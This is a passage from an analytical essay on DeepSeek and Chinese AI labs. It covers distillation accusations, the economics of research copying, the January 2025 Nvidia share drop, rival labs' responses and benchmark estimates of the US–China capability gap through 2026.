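Since R1 came out, American companies have accused Chinese labs of distilling their models without permission. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people they believed were linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024. On 29 January 2025, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". In a February 2026 memo to members of Congress, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on what American labs had developed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek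 of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026).

Later that month, Anthropic made more detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said it had identified the labs from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw the lab redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

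Anthropic later reported much larger numbers, which appear in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The token estimates in the table assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from Lambert.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Estimated tokens | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 12.1 million in 14 days |
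| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 23 million in three months |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | not given |
| Alibaba | none | none | 151 million in three months |

The February figures do little to explain how DeepSeek built V3 and R1. MiniMax accounted for almost 80% of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, argues that even if the extracted text were divided among the three labs, each share would exceed R1's fine-tuning data by orders of magnitude. That may be true of MiniMax, but DeepSeek's estimated 1.5 billion tokens are fewer than the 4 to 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates for R1's data. Anthropic also did not say when DeepSeek's exchanges took place, and they may have come after R1.

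But the value of tokens depends on more than their number. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers during reinforcement learning and asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. A few billion well-chosen tokens were enough to make Qwen much better at mathematics.

In September 2026 the American government made a broader claim when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since late 2024. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They also pointed out that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excludes the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek probably paid little for such data. At $15 per million tokens, which Anthropic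 long charged for text from its mid-range models, 1.5 billion tokens would cost $22,500. The research and computing that the data would have saved matter more, but neither the agencies nor Anthropic has measured those savings.

When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said that V3's base model was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained text written by OpenAI's models. It denied deliberately adding such text during the last phase of pre-training. If that is right, V3 learned a little from OpenAI's models indirectly, as probably every recent model has. A Chinese engineer quoted in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* argued that DeepSeek could have reached R1-Zero's level without any of OpenAI's data. The Hong Kong team's results support this, though the team also started from a model that may have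 learned from other models' text.

The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to settle claims that one lab distilled another's models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A Moonshot employee replied that Fable had been public for only 15 days before K3 came out (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). That is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's outputs, but a lab could fine-tune a finished model on a few billion tokens in two weeks, and Moonshot could have used older Claude models for much longer. In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

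Most replies have not addressed the evidence. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-owned Global Times, reports that China's commerce ministry called the American agencies' claims groundless and said distillation was a common practice that American companies also use. Others accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. That is a reasonable objection on grounds of fairness, but it is irrelevant to whether the labs distilled Claude.

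It seems very likely that several Chinese labs collected large amounts of text from American models, since three American companies and three government agencies have reported it. It is less clear whether this was illegal. A lawyer quoted by Geopolitechs thought it would be hard to prove copyright infringement if a lab had used only a model's outputs, although the labs may have broken the companies' terms of service.

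Nobody knows how much distillation helped. CNAS explains that a proper test would involve training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. CNAS argues that these companies would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation weren't helping. That is a good reason to think it helps, but not that it helps a lot, because the text is so cheap compared with training a model that even a small improvement could justify the expense.

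### What copying does to the reward for research

Free-riding makes discoveries less profitable for the labs that pay for them. Suppose a research project costs R and has a probability p of producing a new ability, which earns the lab an extra profit of π a month until rivals copy it after T months. The project is worth starting when

p × π × T > R

If a research project costs $60 million, has a 50% chance of success and would earn $20 million a month while the lab is ahead, the lab needs a lead of more than six months to make a profit on average. With a lead of only four months, roughly the time between o1 and R1, it would lose money on average. The project might still be worth far more than $60 million to all labs and their customers together.

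The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a competitive market will tend to spend too little on research, because inventors can't capture the full value of what they discover. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz found a similar problem in finance in 1980. If share prices already reflected all information, nobody could profit from gathering it, so nobody would pay to do so.

The spread of gains between labs complicates the claim that the research market is efficient. A large improvement could remain undiscovered even if every lab is behaving sensibly, because the lab that found it would have to share the benefits with others. An outsider might then think that every lab had overlooked a profitable project, when it would not have been profitable for the lab that pursued it.

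Free-riding by rivals should discourage research into new abilities, such as o1's, more than research into efficiency. A method that halves training costs keeps saving its inventor money even after rivals adopt it, though competition may force the inventor to pass some of the savings on to customers. The inventor can also keep the method secret, because rivals can't tell from a model's answers how cheaply the lab trained it. A new ability is harder to protect, because selling a model that reasons well shows rivals that such a model is possible and gives them answers they could use as training data.

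Labs can partly defend themselves against distillation. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, and Anthropic said in October 2026 that its new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99%. Kratsios expects such defences to weaken labs that rely on distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A lab could protect itself more fully by not releasing its best models, but it would lose the revenue from selling them.

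DeepSeek publishes most of its discoveries. Liang said in his 2024 interview that a closed approach gives a company only a temporary advantage, and that DeepSeek loses little by publishing and attracts talented people by doing so. Publishing may make sense for a lab that is behind even on purely commercial grounds, since it has less of a lead to lose.

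## How did rival labs and investors respond?

In late December 2024, DeepSeek published V3's methods and the $5.6 million cost of its training run. A lab should change its plans if it learns that it has overlooked a large saving, but it has little reason to if it already had equivalent methods. Investors' reactions are weaker evidence than those of labs because few investors can judge a technical report, yet people often cite the fall in Nvidia's share price as proof that DeepSeek had done something extraordinary.

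### Why did Nvidia's shares fall a month late?

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 16.86%. The company lost $589 billion in value, more than any company had ever lost in one day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). In an efficient market, prices should already reflect public information, but DeepSeek's V3 report had been public for a month.

| Date | Event |
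|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 and gives the cost of its final run |
| 11 January 2025 | DeepSeek launches a mobile app |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 26 January | The app overtakes ChatGPT on Apple's American download chart |
| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall 17% |

*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of a social network, notes that R1 drew immediate attention among machine-learning researchers, while wider public attention peaked a week later. Some people had expected a model like R1. The policy analyst Dean Ball says he bet that a Chinese lab would reproduce o1 within three months of its release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, confirms the bet but thinks R1 was better and came sooner than people should have expected.

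Investors could have concluded from V3's report in December that AI would need fewer chips, but they probably didn't look closely until the app became popular. Another explanation for the delay is that they were reacting to the popularity itself, since more than a million people downloaded the app that weekend and might otherwise have paid for an American product. But this should have hurt companies that sell AI models more than companies that sell chips. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, found that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, lost only 2.1% between 24 and 27 January and Meta gained 1.9%, while an index of the world's semiconductor companies lost 12%.

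Many of them also misunderstood what they saw. Besides the confusion over the $5.6 million, Fortune (2025) reported on the day of the crash that R1 was small enough to run on a laptop. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 GB even at 8 bits each. Only the much smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 would fit on a laptop.

Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock* suggests that traders may instead have been tipped off about President Trump's plans for tariffs on Taiwanese chips, which he announced later that day. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, fell 12%, and there was no second fall after the announcement. The article presents this theory as unproven. It doesn't easily explain why AMD, which also relies on TSMC, fell only 6%. It also doesn't explain why electricity companies such as Vistra and Constellation fell, or why a data-centre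 fund in Singapore lost 3.6%, as Fortune's *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership* (2025) reported. Lower expected demand for data centres would explain all of these.

Nvidia's shares fell by 17% in January, although V3's low cost had been public since December. Investors therefore seem to have misjudged the technical news, either by missing it in December or by overreacting in January, unless the app's success really justified cutting hundreds of billions of dollars from chipmakers' value. This supports Yudkowsky's doubts about how efficient even real markets are, but it is weak evidence about the research market, because engineers at rival labs could understand V3's report on the day it came out.

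### Did investors overreact?

In the event study *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, Yue Zhao (2025) tried to separate shares' reaction to news from their ordinary movements. Zhao measured each company's abnormal return, which is its actual return minus the return a pricing model predicts. The model, by Fama and Kenneth French, uses the return on the whole market and the differences in return between small and large companies and between cheap and expensive shares. From 21 to 28 January, the abnormal returns added up to −4.6% for companies that supply AI models or hardware.

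The study's main result is about companies that use AI. Zhao counted how often American companies had mentioned generative AI in calls with investors in 2023 and 2024. The half that mentioned it most gained 1.2% relative to the others, worth about $200 billion in total, and the gains did not reverse over the following month. Investors apparently expected AI's users to benefit from a cheap open model, and were therefore not selling everything connected with AI. Users would benefit under any of the four explanations of DeepSeek's costs, so the result doesn't help to choose between them.

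Nvidia's shares recovered almost 9% the next day. By January 2026 they had risen 58% from their low, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Since they had fallen 17% in the crash, this put them about 31% above their pre-crash price. Hassabis called the market's response a "massive overreaction". The recovery alone doesn't prove him right, because a year of other news also affected the price.

Investors' indifference to an earlier Google model is better evidence. According to Patel and colleagues, Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1. It cost less to use than R1 and scored higher on the few tests that Google published. If cheap reasoning was bad news for Nvidia, Google's model should have caused some alarm too. A commentary listed on Tufts University's *Faculty & Staff Media* page similarly gives the ordinary-progress explanation, that costs were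 collapsing across the industry and DeepSeek was one example.

Investors reacted faster to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 than they had to R1, and they reacted differently. In Taboga's figures, Nvidia fell only 4.6%, while Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese labs that compete directly with Moonshot, fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Taboga thinks investors saw R1 as news about how much compute AI needs, but K3 as another strong competitor. K3 cost almost seven times as much as R1 per token of output, and Moonshot had not advertised an unusually cheap training run. This interpretation is plausible, but the figures are raw price changes over a few days when chip shares also fell more widely and fighting resumed between the United States and Iran.

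### OpenAI already had a cheaper model

On the day of the crash, Altman publicly called R1 impressive, "particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price", and promised much better models, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek's R1 is an impressive model, says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2025). He also said OpenAI would bring some releases forward and that compute mattered more than ever.

OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, on 31 January. It had announced the model on 20 December, before V3 came out, and had planned to release it around the end of January. The table shows the prices of o3-mini and some other models in dollars per million tokens.

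| Model | Date | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | $1.10 | $4.40 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $75.00 | $150.00 |
| o3 | April 2025 | $10.00 | $40.00 |
| o3 after a price cut | June 2025 | $2.00 | $8.00 |

o3-mini cost twice as much as R1 but about 93% less than o1-preview. OpenAI couldn't have developed it in the eleven days after R1's release, so it must already have known how to make reasoning much cheaper. This is what the ordinary-progress explanation predicts. But prices are an imperfect guide to costs. OpenAI may have been making a large profit on o1, and it could have lowered o3-mini's price at the last moment because of R1. Mercer and colleagues counted two OpenAI price cuts in the days before they wrote in early February.

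GPT-4.5 was a very large model, long in development, and its output cost 68 times as much as R1's. OpenAI's decision to sell it at that price suggests that the company had not concluded it was wasting most of its compute. But it may have had little choice, since it had already paid for the training.

The cut in o3's price is easier to reconcile with missed efficiency gains. OpenAI said that the model was the same and that the software running it had become more efficient. If the whole 80% cut came from lower costs, OpenAI had found a 5x saving in inference costs five months after V3's report. The saving could not have come from a new design such as latent attention, because that would have required further training. Some of it could have come from DeepSeek's published methods for running large models, but OpenAI did not say so. OpenAI may also have accepted a lower profit margin.

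American labs didn't have to match DeepSeek's prices to keep their customers. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter, where customers can easily switch between models. It found that closed models still handled about 80% of tokens between May and September 2025, although they cost around six times as much as open ones on average. Customers were also paying for reliability, support and convenience, so price comparisons overstate the pressure on labs to copy DeepSeek's methods.

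### Visible reasoning and open weights

R1 showed users its full reasoning, while OpenAI had hidden o1's. Mowshowitz thought the visible reasoning helped make the app popular, because people trust a model more when they can see how it interprets a question. Altman said on 31 January that OpenAI would show more of its models' reasoning, and credited R1 with the change. A week later, OpenAI began showing a more detailed summary of o3-mini's reasoning, though still not the original text. Anthropic showed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February.

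Anthropic and Google partly reversed the change in May 2025, when both switched to summaries for their newest models. This fits the follower explanation because it suggests that leading labs took the risk of distillation seriously, but it doesn't show how much DeepSeek had gained from distillation.

Altman also said on 31 January that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Taboga compares this with the software industry's response to free programs such as Linux, when established companies gave away some software and made money from the services around it. The release had more to do with competition for developers than with training costs, and it doesn't clearly support any of the four explanations.

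The loss of OpenAI's lead is more informative. Ben Thompson, in a passage quoted by Gruber (2025), wrote that o1 had been the only reasoning model on the market and the clearest sign of OpenAI's leadership, though he overlooked Google's reasoning model. Altman conceded after R1 that OpenAI would have a smaller lead than in previous years. This supports the follower explanation's claim about speed, since R1 came only four months after o1. Hassabis, who headed a competing lab and so had a reason to play down DeepSeek's work, said in February 2025 that DeepSeek had used known techniques and made no new scientific advance. His account fits either the follower or the ordinary-progress explanation.

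### Alarm at Meta

Meta behaved most like a company that had missed something. *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), citing The Information, reported that the company had set up four teams to study DeepSeek. Two would investigate how DeepSeek had cut the cost of training and inference, one would examine its training data, and one would consider redesigning Llama. An infrastructure director had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's model might outperform the next version of Llama. Mowshowitz quotes an anonymous post, apparently by a Meta employee, that describes engineers "moving frantically to dissect DeepSeek" and managers worried about justifying their budget.

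Meta officially replied that it regularly evaluates all competing models. That is surely true, and assigning a few dozen engineers is a cheap precaution even for a lab that expects to learn little. But a lab that already had equivalent methods would be unlikely to need two teams to work out where the savings came from. Meta's use of two teams is the best evidence in any lab's response that efficiency gains had been missed, though it concerns a company whose training methods were already behind those of the leading American labs.

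CNBC later reported that R1 had led Meta to reconsider Llama 4's design and choose a mixture of experts, over the objections of some staff (quoted in Siegler, *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake*). That account is hard to reconcile with signs that Meta had started training these models before V3 came out. Perhaps Meta had been developing dense and mixture-of-experts versions at the same time, and chose the latter because of R1. Fortune (2025) reports that people considered Llama 4 a flop when it came out in April, so if Meta did copy DeepSeek, knowing the methods was not enough to produce a well-received model.

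Meta then became less willing to share its work. Some employees were upset that R1 had used parts of Llama's architecture, according to Newsio's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025), and the company began planning a model whose weights outsiders could not download. Siegler says that DeepSeek largely distilled R1 from Llama, but this seems backwards, since DeepSeek trained Llama models on R1's outputs. The employees' complaint still fits the follower explanation, because DeepSeek could learn from what Meta had published.

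### Chinese rivals cut prices first

DeepSeek's competitors in China had reacted to its low costs eight months before Wall Street did. When DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 at about 1 yuan ($0.14) per million input tokens, it started a price war. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, soon offered a lower price. Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97%, and Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, made two of its smaller models free.

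On 22 January 2025, two days after R1's release, ByteDance launched Doubao-1.5-pro, another mixture-of-experts model, which Mercer and colleagues describe as better than GPT-4o and 50 times cheaper. Two days was far too little time to copy R1. Alibaba followed with Qwen2.5-Max on 29 January and, in March, an open-weight reasoning model, QwQ-32B, which it said performed about as well as R1. It had released a preview of QwQ in November, before R1 came out. These releases fit the ordinary-progress explanation, but they also fit the different-constraints explanation, because all these companies worked under the same export controls.

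Baidu changed its strategy more than the others. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued in 2024 that closed models were better, but in February 2025 the company promised to open-source its Ernie 4.5 model. In March it made its chatbot free and launched a reasoning model, Ernie X1, which it said matched R1 at half the price. X1 came two months after R1, which is long enough to copy some published methods, so it could reflect efficiency gains Baidu had missed earlier, ordinary progress, or imitation of R1. The free chatbot mostly shows that Baidu was afraid of losing users.

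### Did companies spend less on compute?

Meta, Alphabet and Amazon increased their spending on data centres, according to their own announcements, even though investors had feared that technology companies would cut it. The table gives their capital spending in billions of dollars. Most of it is for AI and data centres, although Amazon's also includes warehouses.

| Company | Spent in 2024 | Plan for 2025, early in the year | Plan for 2025, in October |
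|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 39 | 60 to 65 | 70 to 72 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 75 | 91 to 93 |
| Amazon | 83 | about 100 | about 125 |

Meta announced its plan three days before the crash, and Alphabet and Amazon announced theirs in the following two weeks. All three could have read V3's report by then. In China, Alibaba promised in February to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years. Insurance Journal reported in January 2026 that analysts expected Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft to spend about $475 billion that year.

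Labs usually put savings from efficiency into better models, as Amodei had argued, so these companies could have learned from DeepSeek and still spent more. Their higher spending is therefore compatible with all four explanations, including missed gains. It is evidence only against the investors' assumption that greater efficiency would reduce demand for chips.

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had rejected that assumption on the day of the crash by citing the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal, because cheaper steam power would find so many new uses. For AI, suppose that demand follows

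Q ∝ p^(−ε)

where Q is the amount of AI output people buy, p is its price, and ε measures how strongly they respond to price. If an improvement with a compute multiplier of m cuts the price by the same factor, Q grows by m^ε, but each unit takes 1/m as much compute. Total compute therefore changes by a factor of

m^(ε − 1)

Total compute use rises if ε, the price elasticity of demand, is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. With a 10x efficiency improvement, total compute would rise 3.2-fold if ε is 1.5 and fall by more than two thirds if ε is 0.5. Greater efficiency therefore leads to Jevons's result, a rise in total use, only if customers' demand grows enough.

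Use of AI grew. Taboga estimates that weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026, about 109 times as much. Traffic for closed models from the four leading American labs rose 39-fold, even though their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%. Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025, and $82 billion in the same months of 2026. Within days of the crash, Patel and colleagues had already noticed higher demand affecting the price of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

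Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice, which is plausible but hard to prove. If prices had fallen tenfold and nothing else had changed, the growth on OpenRouter would imply an ε of about 2. But models also became much more capable, reasoning and agents used more tokens per task, and OpenRouter became more popular. Many customers chose better models over cheaper ones. So demand might have grown almost as much even if the cost of a given level of capability had not fallen.

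Nvidia's revenue doesn't clearly show how cheaper AI affected demand for the company's chips either. Mowshowitz thought cheaper AI would increase that demand, but also that Nvidia could have sold every chip it made anyway. If so, a moderate fall in demand would have shortened the queue of buyers without reducing sales. Still, the glut that investors feared in January 2025 had not appeared by July 2026, when Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it couldn't serve them all.

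## Did efficiency close the gap with better-funded labs?

If compute-poor labs could keep finding large savings that richer labs had missed, they should have caught up in the two years after V3, or even moved ahead. To see what catching up would take, we can convert a lag in months into compute. If the leaders have A times as much effective compute as a follower, and theirs grows by a factor of G each year, then

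lag in years = ln A / ln G

If the leaders increase their training compute 4x a year and software progress adds another 3x, their effective compute grows 12x a year. They then have about 5.2 times as much effective compute as a follower eight months behind. If that follower has only a tenth of their actual compute, it must already be about 1.9 times as efficient as they are. It will stay eight months behind if its effective compute grows as fast as theirs. To catch up within two years while its actual compute grows at the same rate as theirs, it would have to improve its efficiency about 6.9x a year, compared with their 3x. If software progress were 10x a year instead, an eight-month lag would equal an almost 12x difference in effective compute, and a follower with a tenth of the leaders' actual compute would need no efficiency advantage.

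A lag that kept shrinking towards zero would have been good evidence that compute-poor labs were finding more gains than their rivals. DeepSeek could still be finding overlooked gains even if its lag held steady, because it publishes its methods and richer labs can use them too.

### The American government's test of V4

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To put models on a single scale, it borrowed a method that psychologists use for school exams. The probability that model i solves task j is

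p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. Both are estimated together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, so a model gets more credit for solving tasks that others fail. Each field counts equally.

On the resulting scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

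The gap varied a lot between tests, as this selection shows.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics competition) | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench (translating programs into other languages) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
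| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% | – |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 appeared about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old, but the company itself estimated a lag of three to six months. The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. V4 did worst on tests that DeepSeek's report left out, and CAISI had committed to its list of tests before seeing any results. Two of those tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, use tasks that are not public, so a lab can't have trained on them, even by accident.

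The private tests are also the easiest part of the evaluation to criticise, because DeepSeek and other outsiders can't check them. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test used on V4, so it counted for about as much as three mathematics tests combined. The agency also gave every model the same simple agent program and a limited number of tokens, and it acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers' for reasons like these. But it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a serious mistake in running V4 unlikely.

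The agency also has a stake in the result. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, the Commerce Secretary announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That evaluation compared R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1. These fields were still among DeepSeek's weaker ones in 2026. The eight-month estimate therefore seems closer to the truth than the two months that DeepSeek's scores imply, but someone who cared mainly about mathematics could reasonably call V4 almost level.

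### Did the lag shrink?

Epoch AI has tracked the gap for longer, using an index that combines many benchmarks. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In November 2025, CAISI found that the most capable Chinese model was Kimi K2 Thinking, which came from Moonshot rather than DeepSeek.

The lag stayed roughly steady even though the American labs had far more compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that the capability gap barely changed because the compute gap was also nearly constant. In April 2026 it thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, and quoted Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying it might be widening.

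Later results look somewhat better for the followers. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to OpenAI's six-month-old GPT-5.2 and similar in cybersecurity to the four-month-old Opus 4.6. But the evaluation did not test abstract reasoning, one of V4's weak points, so the lag may have fallen from eight months to six partly because the tests changed. On the private PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, slightly below V4.

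Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as V3. Analysts thought it could narrow the American lead to "weeks", Shen reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026). A joint British and American test soon gave reason to doubt this. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) suggests distillation as a possible explanation. That would make sense if American models refuse to write many attacks, leaving rivals few examples to copy.

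In the same month, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. American models had made unusually large advances in spring 2026, so a model only a few months behind them could score much lower. By December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's October model had matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest network. The institute concluded that the gap had stayed about the same.

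The lag also depends on how one measures it. The commentator scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that labs release models at intervals, so there is often no American model with exactly the same score as a Chinese one. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January and 120 in July, and a Chinese model scores 110 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind the January model but only three months behind the July model. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 110 in April, which puts the lag at six months. Differences of a few months between estimates may therefore mean very little.

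| Models | Measured by | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall | 7 months on average |
| Open-weight models, most of 2025 | UK AISI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | Overall | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Overall | 6 months |
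| Open-weight models, July 2026 | UK AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | UK AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 months |

Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found a difference of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, which suggests that the gap has nearly closed. But a small difference is hard to interpret when many models score close to full marks. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match an American model on one index, and was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on another.

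The lag probably fell a little in 2026. If it fell from eight months to five, with effective compute growing 12x a year, the leaders' advantage shrank from 5.2x to 2.8x. The followers would have gained about 1.9x on the leaders, and better methods, more chips or distillation could each explain that gain. These estimates cover only models that the testers could use, so the real gap is larger if American labs keep stronger models for themselves.

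### Cheaper at the same level

A lab leads in capability if it has the best model, whatever its price, and in cost if it offers a given capability for less than anyone else, even if better models exist. The two are easy to confuse because a follower usually reaches a level of capability after the cost of reaching it has fallen for everyone. A Chinese model that costs a tenth as much as an American model from a year earlier may not lead in cost. Its cost should be compared with that of the cheapest American model of the same quality on the same date.

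Chinese labs do well when the comparison is about training compute. The table uses estimates of training compute and capability from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140 |
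| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the compute. It came out a little over eight months later. Over that time, ordinary efficiency gains of 3x a year would explain only a 2.2x reduction in compute, and gains of 10x a year only a 5x reduction. Alibaba's Qwen3 also beat OpenAI's gpt-oss with the same amount of compute. OpenAI designed gpt-oss to be cheap to run, which may have made it less capable, and the compute totals leave out anything a rival used to train a model that the lab distilled. Still, it would be hard to argue from these figures that Chinese labs were less efficient. GPT-5 was better than all of these models, and it probably took more than ten times as much compute.

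Running costs were closer. In 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. To compare costs with V4 Pro, CAISI looked for American models that were not much worse on public benchmarks or much more expensive per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified, with a capability score of 749 against V4's 800, a difference within the margin of error. On tasks that both models solved, V4 was cheaper to run in five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

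To find out whether richer labs had missed a large saving, we need to compare V4 with its cheapest equivalent, although a customer would save far more by choosing V4 over one of the large American models. Even on its best benchmark, V4 was only about 2.1 times cheaper. Prices also include profit, so if half of OpenAI's price was profit and DeepSeek sold V4 at cost, the two models cost about the same to run on that benchmark. The method leaves out the cost of tasks that either model failed, so it may make whichever model wastes more tokens on hard problems look cheaper than it is.

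DeepSeek then cut its prices sharply. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens and come from Franzen (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*.

| Model, September 2026 | Reused input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | $0.20 | $1.20 |
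| Kimi K3 | $0.30 | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.40 | $4.00 | $20.00 |
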